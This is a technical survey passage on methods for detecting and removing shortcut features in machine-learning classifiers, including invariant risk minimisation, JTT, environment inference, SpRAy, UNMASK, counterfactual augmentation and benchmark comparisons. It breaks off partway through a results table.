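*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced a method that needs only a label for each example's environment, meaning the place, time or other conditions in which it was collected. In the paper's example, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The developer doesn't have to know that grass is a shortcut. Grass predicts the label to a different degree in each country, while a cow's shape predicts it equally well in both, so comparing the countries can separate the two features. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data,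 which discards the information about each example's environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a network as a representation Φ followed by a last layer w. It requires one last layer to be the best possible in every environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ R_e(w, Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other last layer gives a lower R_e with this Φ

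With the usual losses, a representation can meet this requirement only if the expected label given each of its values is the same in every environment. In the causal model of Makar and colleagues, the content X\* satisfies this condition because P(Y | X\*) is the same in all environments that differ only in P(V | Y).

The exact problem is hard to solve, since every change to the representation means finding the best last layer for each environment again. The practical version multiplies the network's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if a different w would reduce the loss in any environment:

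minimise Σ [R_e + λ × (slope of R_e at w = 1)²]

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on the coloured-digit task that Behnam and Wang later used. Colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test data. They flipped the label for a random 25% of the images, so the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. The table compares a predictor that uses only colour with one that uses only shape, each with its confidence set to match its accuracy on the pooled training data.

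| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the indicated label | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| How often that label is right | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
| Loss, summed over environments | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Squared slopes, summed | 0.015 | 0 |

A confidence of 0.85 is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the colour predictor is penalised in both. It still has the lower total unless λ is above about 19, so the penalty has to be strong.

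Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% on the test data. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey digits, which had no colour to use, reached 73.0% on the test data.

Two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments, because the shortcut is equally reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relationship the method is meant to find.

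### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM can fail even with unlimited data. In their model, content features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship between shortcut features and the label varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the network is also linear, the best solution to the IRM problem is the ideal predictor only when there are more environments than shortcut features.

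The penalty can miss a shortcut with only two shortcut features and two environments. Suppose the blueness and brightness of a photograph average +2 and +1 for waterbirds in the first environment, and +1 and +2 in the second. For landbirds the signs are reversed, and each feature varies independently with a variance of 1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages +3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds in both. A classifier that uses the sum is right 98% of the time in both environments and incurs no penalty. If the signs reversed in a third environment, it would be right 2% of the time.

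A photograph can contain many shortcut features, but developers rarely have more than a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only shortcut features can meet IRM's requirement and make fewer training errors than the ideal predictor.

For non-linear networks, they constructed a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero, and the number of examples needed to tell it apart from the ideal predictor grows exponentially with the number of shortcut features. In an environment different enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input. If the shortcut reverses there, nearly all its answers can be wrong.

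This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but training may not find it. On the coloured digits, two environments were enough to make the network rely mostly on shape, though colour was the only shortcut.

Large networks weaken IRM's penalty much as they weaken importance weights and group DRO. Once a network fits every training example with a large margin, the slopes that IRM penalizes are close to zero whatever features the network uses. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) cites work that attributes IRM's weak results with large networks mainly to overfitting.

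### Groups inferred from a network's mistakes

Many datasets don't record environments either. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method, JTT, that uses a network's mistakes instead:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation that it doesn't memorise the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, giving the misclassified examples more weight.

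In the invented collection of 1,000 bird photographs, a first network that used only the background would misclassify exactly the 100 in the rare groups. Giving those 100 photographs nine times the weight of the others would balance the collection, as importance weights do, but nobody would have to label the backgrounds.

Now suppose the first network used only the bird and was right 85% of the time on either background. It would misclassify 135 common photographs and 15 rare ones. Rare photographs would make up 10% of its errors, the same as their share of the collection, so giving the errors more weight would leave the association unchanged.

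The method is therefore a bet that the first network learns the shortcut before the content, so that its errors mark the minority groups. The research on early training described above gives reasons to expect this, at least when the shortcut is simpler or stronger than the content. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how good the bet has to be. If the shortcut matches the label in a share ρ of the data, and the first network departs from the shortcut in a share ε of each group, then

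minority share of the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

The table applies this formula to two strengths of association.

| First network's answers that follow the shortcut | Minority share of errors, 95% association | Minority share of errors, 99% association |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 72% | 33% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

If the first model departs from the shortcut even occasionally, JTT gives extra weight to many majority examples, because the majority is so much larger. Wrong labels have the same effect. If 99% of birds matched their background and 1% of the labels were wrong, about half of the photographs that a background rule misclassified would be mislabelled, and JTT would give those extra weight too.

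JTT can also fail when the first network makes too few mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left JTT out of its CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate after ordinary training was only about 3%, too low for the reweighted training to converge.

### Inferred environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) combines the same assumption with IRM. The developer trains a reference network in the ordinary way and keeps it fixed. An optimisation procedure then divides the training examples into two environments so that the reference network violates IRM's requirement as much as possible. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes this division as a list of probabilities, one for each example. Finally, the developer trains a new network with IRM or a similar method, treating the inferred environments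 as real.

Suppose the reference network uses only the background. The worst division puts the 900 birds that match their background in one environment and the 100 that don't in the other. A water background then always means a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second, so no last layer that uses the background can be best in both. The bird's appearance is equally informative in both, so IRM can use it.

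If the reference network used only the bird, the worst division would instead separate typical-looking birds from misleading ones, and IRM would then discourage the second network from using the bird. In the paper's experiments, the method found useful environments only when the reference network relied on the shortcut, so improving the reference network can make the final classifier worse.

### A classifier that keeps the inferred groups

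JTT and environment inference use the inferred groups only during training, whereas Garg and colleagues build them into the classifier, which they call a neural classification tree. They first train a network to predict the label, then split each class into an easy branch for the examples it got right and a hard branch for the rest. With two kinds of bird, the network then learns to predict four classes. The splitting can continue for another round. For a new photograph, the branch with the highest score gives the kind of bird and shows whether the photograph resembles the easy or the hard examples.

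On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, while the easy branch kept 92.3% of those on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people received 73.3% of the blond men. The separation was poorer on skin images in which coloured patches mark many of the benign lesions, with the hard benign branch receiving 47.3% of the benign images without a patch.

The tree's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. But on a set of handwritten digits where the rare group consisted of eights, the tree reached 93.7%, no better than the 93.9% from ordinary training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn.

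### Looking at what the network uses

Another approach is to examine a trained network and let a person decide which of the patterns it relies on are shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. SpRAy starts with an attribution map for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. The map is computed by working backwards from the score, dividing it among the parts of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

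Nobody can study thousands of such maps one by one, so SpRAy groups similar ones. It links each map to the maps most like it, then looks for clusters with few links between them. Each cluster should correspond to one way the classifier reaches its answer. An investigator then looks at a few examples from each cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters among the horse pictures for an older type of classifier that was not a neural network. One showed a horse and rider, another hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two a source tag in the corner of upright or wide photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier's answer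 changed to "horse".

A neural network trained on the same photographs ignored the tag but used a different shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the images square, which usually continued the plain blue of the sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand.

Delzer and Bender explain how the clusters can replace auxiliary labels. A person examines each cluster and gives all its members one label, and a method such as group DRO then uses these labels. Instead of pixels, the clustering can use maps of a deeper layer, which can separate features that overlap in the image, such as an object's colour and texture. The investigator still has to choose how many clusters to look for, a decision that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes as critical. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex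 or the minority groups are very small.

Achara and colleagues' method requires an auxiliary label, so it can't reveal an unknown factor. It is useful for finding where a known factor appears in the images, and whether it appears in more than one way. In chest X-rays with sex as V, the shortcut regions were mainly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the regions relevant to the diagnosis were in the lungs.

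Damping the shortcut regions and strengthening the other regions worked best for shortcuts with a clear location. On Waterbirds, one round reduced a transformer's 41.6-point accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 9.7 points, and five rounds reduced it by 17.7. On tissue slides, where staining and scanner type affect the whole image, five rounds reduced a gap of 31.6 points by only 6.6.

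### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automated both the search for shortcuts and the judgement of what counts as one. Their system, UNMASK, gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The model proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on, and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the code might check whether the second of two sentences contains a word such as "never". The system runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data.

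An association between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses the pattern. UNMASK therefore checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different. If it does, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning relevant to the task. Code then confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the edit kept that meaning. If the edits clearly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

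On MultiNLI, the system selected ten patterns, including negation and the number of words the two sentences share. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar language model with stronger pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was very strongly associated with contradiction.

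In film reviews, the system found words that predicted whether the review was positive, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test as shortcuts. This is correct, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

The confirmed patterns can also define groups for the methods described earlier. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand, so the automatic groups were about as good. Six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered all of the eight groups that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female".

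The approach has two main limits. It can't find shortcuts that simple code can't detect, such as topic or writing style. Also, an edit that removes one pattern may change other things, so the measured effect may not come from that pattern alone.

### Two worlds with the same training data

All these methods use something besides the inputs and their labels, even if only an assumption about how networks learn. Lin and colleagues show why this is necessary by describing two ways of producing a set of coloured digits, each with two environments of equal size.

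| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Shape, right 75% of the time | Colour, right 85% of the time |
| Shortcut | Colour, right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other | Shape, right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other |
| Both right | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Neither right | 3.75% | 3.75% |

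The two datasets are statistically identical once their environments are pooled. A training procedure that receives only the pooled images and labels will therefore produce the same kind of classifier in both worlds. A classifier that relies on colour fails in World A when the colours change, and one that relies on shape fails in World B when the shapes change. More data would not help, but environment labels would, because they show which feature is equally reliable in both environments.

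Lin and colleagues built both datasets and trained networks on them. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Accuracy on test data | World A (shape is the content) | World B (colour is the content) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Environment inference did as well as IRM in World A without being given the environments, but in World B it did far worse than ordinary training. Colour is the more reliable feature in both pooled datasets, so the reference network relied on colour in both. The inferred environments then steered the second network towards shape, which was harmful in World B because colour is the content there and shape is the shortcut.

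Lin and colleagues prove that this example generalizes. They define the content as the direct causes of the label, and show that whenever a dataset mixes several environments and contains a shortcut, some other causal process with different content would produce the same data. The theorem doesn't show that inferring groups usually fails. In photographs of birds, for example, the background is the shortcut and networks do learn it early. But a person has to supply the fact that the task is about birds, because it can't be learned from the pooled data.

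As a compromise, Lin and colleagues use a variable that is often available, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, also looks for the division into environments that most violates IRM's requirement, but the division can depend only on this variable. ZIN therefore can't simply separate examples by whether a feature gives the right label, as environment inference can. For ZIN to work, the shortcut's reliability has to change with the variable.

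### What each method assumes

The table lists what each method uses in place of auxiliary labels on the training data.

| Method | Extra information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Environment labels | Only the shortcut's link to the label varies, and there are enough environments |
| ZIN | Time, place or similar | The shortcut's reliability varies with this information |
| JTT | None in training | The first network's errors are mostly minority examples |
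| Environment inference | None in training | The reference network relies on the shortcut |
| Neural classification tree | None | The shortcut is easier to learn than the content |
| SpRAy | A person's judgement | The shortcut forms a visible cluster that a person can recognise |
| UNMASK | A language model's knowledge of the task | Simple code can detect the shortcut |

JTT and environment inference need no group labels in training, but both have settings to choose, such as how much extra weight to give the misclassified examples. Researchers usually choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data whose groups they know. Garg and colleagues' comparison includes seven methods, besides ordinary training, that need no group labels for the training data. Four of them use group labels for the validation data: JTT, environment inference, last-layer retraining and Correct-n-Contrast.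 Idrissi and colleagues found that labels used only to choose settings can account for much of the gain in worst-group accuracy.

A developer who has a small labelled set can also train a network on it to predict the groups of the remaining examples. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), a method called Spread Spurious Attribute does this and then applies group DRO.

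The neural classification tree avoids the need for validation labels by measuring accuracy on the groups it has inferred. Garg and colleagues report that this estimate closely tracked true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. But the estimate relies on the same assumption as the tree, so a developer can't use it to check whether that assumption holds.

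## Editing the input to cancel a shortcut

Another way to remove a shortcut is to edit the input instead of constraining the network. A person or a program can try to produce the X(v) from the definition of counterfactual invariance, such as a photograph of the same duck on the other background. If every training photograph came with such a copy, the background would no longer predict the kind of bird.

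Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) study this approach, called counterfactual data augmentation, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, using the causal graph of Makar and colleagues. They show that if the edits are exact, the expected loss over all versions of the examples equals the loss under P° with every value of V equally common. In the invented collection of 1,000 birds, adding a copy of each photograph with the other background would give 500 photographs in each group. All 1,000 birds would count equally, whereas importance weights gave an effective sample size of only 360.

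An editor can also keep the background, replace the duck with a crow and change the label to match. This gives 500 photographs in each group too. The editor only has to know what distinguishes the two kinds of bird, so nobody has to identify the shortcut.

### Text rewritten by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so across the original and edited reviews together, each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label.

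The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 rewritten versions. The linear classifier uses only how often each word occurs.

| Accuracy | Linear, original reviews | Linear, rewritten reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained on both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

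The rewritten test reviews resemble half of the second training set, so some of this gain may come from BERT learning the workers' style. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. The rewriting was slow, at about five minutes per review.

The approach did less well on pairs of sentences. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 1,700 pairs from SNLI, a collection with the same task as MultiNLI, together with edits of those pairs, for a total of 8,300. The resulting model was no more accurate on MultiNLI than one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It was more accurate than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but the edits helped only about as much as the same number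 of new examples. One reason may be that small edits reuse most of the wording. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

The edits also made one shortcut worse. Huang and colleagues added the phrase "and false is not true" to test sentences, which introduces a negation without changing the correct answer. Networks trained on the edited set did worse on these sentences than networks trained on only the 1,700 originals.

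### Edits that miss part of the content

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) attribute these results to the narrow range of the edits. Suppose one sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the other reads "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, number words appear equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore them as if they were a shortcut.

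Joshi and He analysed a linear model in which the content and the shortcut carry equally strong signals. They proved that if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the content's signal, measured by its squared strength, incomplete edits leave the classifier further from the ideal predictor than no edits would.

Their experiments showed the same problem. RoBERTa trained on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions but only 67.8% on edits that replaced words, below the 75.2% it reached on replacements when trained on unedited pairs. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI even when the training set stayed the same size. The workers had also made negation a stronger sign of contradiction than it was in the original pairs, which supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion about their own result.

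Asking workers to avoid a known shortcut may not solve this. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that people told to rewrite sentences without using negation may use another shortcut instead.

### Images edited until the classifier changes its answer

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the classifier itself to decide what to edit. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. It has four steps:

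1. An image generator alters a training image slightly, until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, such as a medical expert, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If only a shortcut has changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. If the content has changed, it gets the new label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

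One application is classifying rat ovarian follicles as "primordial" or "growing". The arrangement of the cells around the egg determines the class, but growing follicles are usually bigger. In a collection of 1,507 images, a rule based only on size would be right 82% of the time. When the generator enlarges a primordial follicle and the classifier labels it "growing", the teacher keeps the label "primordial" because the cells have not changed. This gives the classifier an example of a large primordial follicle, which is rare in the original data.

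The teacher doesn't have to know about the shortcut in advance. The method still works when a group is empty, because the generator can create the missing combination. Delzer and Bender, who had both worked on the method, later compared it with others and found it the most consistent.

The method depends heavily on the teacher and the image generator. On simple synthetic images, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher answered at random, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more images. On tissue slides, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose, but three other generators brought no improvement. In most experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut association, and a developer would rarely have such data.

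### Painting over small shortcuts

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) replaces the teacher with the assumption that shortcuts are small and content is spread out. It places a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens chooses which pixels to replace, and another paints the replacements. The classifier is trained to predict the label while the lens is trained to make it fail, much as in adversarial removal. The lens is penalized if it alters more than a set share of the image, so it does best by removing small, highly predictive details.

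The classifier also receives the unaltered image during training. Without the unaltered image, training oscillated because the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens had removed it, and the lens then stopped removing it.

The researchers added artificial shortcuts to the training images and tested on clean ones. The first three rows of the table use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the other rows use photographs of geese and pelicans.

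| Shortcut in the training images | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| None (CIFAR-10) | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| None (geese and pelicans) | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Text across the whole image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens helped least with the text, the least localised of these shortcuts. The results also depended on how much of the image the lens was allowed to change. For the dot's position, the best limit was about 2.5%, roughly the area of the dot, and a much larger limit let the lens damage the content. Müller and colleagues leave large shortcuts, such as backgrounds, to future work.

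### Averaging over edited versions

All these methods require training, but people who use a large language model often can't retrain it and may have no labelled data. Matton and colleagues therefore edit the input when the model is already in use, a method they call counterfactual test-time augmentation. An editor, usually another language model, rewrites the text once for each value of the shortcut. The original model scores each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the scores.

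Suppose the birds and their surroundings are described in text, both kinds of bird are equally common, and 90% of each kind appear in their usual surroundings. As calculated earlier, if a bird's own description implies a 0.18 probability that it is a waterbird, a perfect learner scores it 0.67 on water and 0.02 on land. The equally weighted average of these scores is 0.35. This average doesn't depend on where the bird originally was, because the editor produces the same two versions either way. However, it is miscalibrated, since only 18% of such birds are waterbirds.

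The optimal weights are the shares of such birds found on each background in the training data. In the earlier count of 1,000 such birds, about 246 were on water, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75:

0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.18

By the law of total probability, averaging the probability of a waterbird over the backgrounds, weighting each background by how often such birds appear on it, gives the probability based on the content alone. The optimal weights therefore recover the ideal predictor.

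| Probability from the content alone | Equal weights | Optimal weight on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Equal weights pull the scores towards 0.5 but keep them in the right order. Each background only adds a constant to the log-odds, so stronger evidence of a waterbird raises both scores and therefore their average. The same is true of any weights that stay fixed across examples, so in theory they all give the same AUROC as the ideal predictor.

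### Finding the weights

The two scores alone don't determine the optimal weights. Suppose that in training about 99% of waterbirds and half of landbirds had been on water. A bird whose appearance made both kinds equally likely would then get the same scores, 0.67 on water and 0.02 on land, but the right answer would be 0.50 instead of 0.18.

A language model also assigns a probability to the text itself by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words or word fragments, and these text probabilities can be used to weight the versions. If the land version is three times as probable as the water version, dividing each probability by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Matton and colleagues prove that these weights are optimal if the model's text probabilities match its training data and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut.

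The second condition is easy to violate. If the land version needs one extra word with a probability of 0.1, that version becomes ten times less probable. Its weight then falls from 0.75 to 0.23, and the final score rises from 0.18 to 0.52.

Matton and colleagues therefore run three checks on a batch of unlabelled texts, and use equal weights if any of them fails:

- **Strength.** Changing the shortcut must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. With a smaller shift, all weights give nearly the same answer. In the bird example the shift is 4.4.
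- **Collapse.** The median weight on any one version must not exceed 0.8. If nearly all the weight usually falls on the same version, the editor may be making that version more fluent.
- **Alignment.** The weight on the version that favours a label should rise as the content gives more evidence for that label, as it does in the last column of the table. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

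Equal weights are safer because, in theory, they harm only calibration, while wrong weights that vary between examples can also harm the ranking.

### Results on two tasks

The experiments used six models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models classified solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The shortcut was a final sentence in which the user said that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the other task, the models used a biography to classify a person as an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

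Matton and colleagues trained the models on data with a 95% association and reversed that association in the test data. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the answer. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the six models.

| | Maths, whole text | Maths, answer only | Occupation, whole text | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
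| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the checks | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Weights from text probabilities worked better in models trained on the whole text, as the theory predicts, since only those models had learned how common each version was. The checks usually identified the better scheme without information about how the model had been trained. On the maths task, equal weights ranked solutions fairly well after whole-text training, but classified only 51.9% of them correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Scores with a good AUROC can therefore be of little use for decisions until someone recalibrates them.

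As before, the more stable method scored lower when the test data kept the training association. The checked method stayed at 0.725, while the unedited maths models reached 0.961 after whole-text training.

The method also helped models that had no training on these tasks. On the maths task, their AUROC rose from 0.113 without editing to 0.609 with equal weights. The unedited score was low because the models tended to agree with the user's opinion. On the occupations task, AUROC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792. A correction that adjusts scores separately for each gender reached 0.806 on that task, but its probabilities were less accurate.

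### When the editor changes more than the shortcut

The maths edits were exact, because a simple rule could replace the final sentence. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet and a set of automatic tests checked the edits. Of the paralegal biographies, the test set included only those that Claude Opus could rewrite successfully, so the results may be better than they would be on unselected text.

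An editor can change the content by mistake. Feder and colleagues consider medical notes, where the writing style of the doctor or nurse can become a shortcut for the diagnosis. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. An editor that imitates this doctor's notes may invent readings for a patient who has none. To prevent this, Feder and colleagues give the editor other information from the patient's record or example notes from similar patients.

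Even edits that preserve the content can leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell rewritten film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Such traces can bring the shortcut back. In the bird collection with its edited copies, 450 of the 500 waterbirds on land would be copies, compared with 50 of the 500 landbirds there. If the copies were slightly blurred, a network could learn that a blurred photograph on land usually shows a waterbird, and so recover the original background.

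*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to cancel some of these side effects when measuring how an attribute of a text affects a model's score. A language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text also tended to correct typing errors. Suppose a positive tone adds 1.0 to the score and clean spelling adds 0.3. The scores of a badly typed negative review and its positive rewrite then differ by 1.3. If the language model rewrites the positive version back into a negative one, both rewrites have clean spelling, and their scores differ by 1.0.

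Their proof assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. Rewriting twice therefore can't correct an editor that, for example, makes texts longer only when it makes them positive. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to correct language models that grade answers. It treats accidental changes to the quality being graded and accidental changes to other attributes as separate sources of error. According to its analysis, checks on the rewrites can miss some mistakes, but the remaining errors should be small compared with the effect of the intended change.

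## How the methods compare when tested

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the datasets, competing methods and settings used to test it. Independent comparisons test several methods under the same conditions and generally find smaller gains. The best method also differs between comparisons, so it matters what each one measured.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

The most direct test changes only the association between V and the label. Müller and Berens use three test sets, in which the association is the same as in training, absent or reversed. A network that ignores the shortcut should score about the same on all three. In their experiment on handwritten digits, with writing style as V, the reversed set separated the methods best. On that set, two methods beat ordinary training by about 10%, and the others by 3% to 9%.

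Researchers using hospital data can weaken an association by reweighting the test patients or matching similar ones. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) does both. A standard network detected an enlarged heart with an AUROC of 0.811 on the ordinary test set, 0.751 after reweighting and 0.666 on matched patients. Matching lowered the AUROC for all eleven findings in the comparison, by 0.07 to 0.19. Some of that drop may occur because matched patients are harder to tell apart for legitimate reasons.

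Worst-group accuracy can be measured without a reversed test set, but it is noisy because the worst group is often the smallest. If a group has 165 test images and the network gets half of them right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Another common check is to train a second classifier to predict V from the network's representation. If it succeeds, the network encodes V, but its answers may not depend on V. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for this difference, which has four steps:

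1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the attribute, such as the patient's age.
2. Train many copies, multiplying the gradient from the second output by a different constant each time. Positive constants make the representation encode age more strongly, and negative ones make it encode age less, as in adversarial removal.
3. Freeze each representation and measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from it.
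4. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

Here, unfairness means that the rates of correct and false alarms change with age. If a network uses age as a shortcut, changing how strongly it encodes age should change its fairness.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They then repeated the experiment after strengthening or removing the link between age and disease in the data. The table shows the rank correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age. A negative value means networks that encoded less about age were fairer.

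| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Link removed | Close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The amount of age information a network encoded did not reliably indicate how much its performance varied with age. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the biased data.

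The test can also suggest that unfairness has another cause. In the data for a skin-disease classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age and was less sensitive to acne in older patients, but changing the age encoding had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The evidence is weak, because this correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut on X-rays.

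The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is, and it is unreliable if the copies don't differ enough in what they encode. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly than usual. Because age is a real risk factor for many diseases, Brown and colleagues count its influence as a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

### Early comparisons with ordinary training

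Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs and sketches. They trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%.

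Their ordinary networks also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where they made this comparison. They suspected that larger networks, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. Most of these datasets test whether a network copes with a new style of image rather than a changed association, so the results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

The exception is the coloured digits on which IRM had first succeeded. The table shows accuracy there, averaged over the three possible test environments.

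| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
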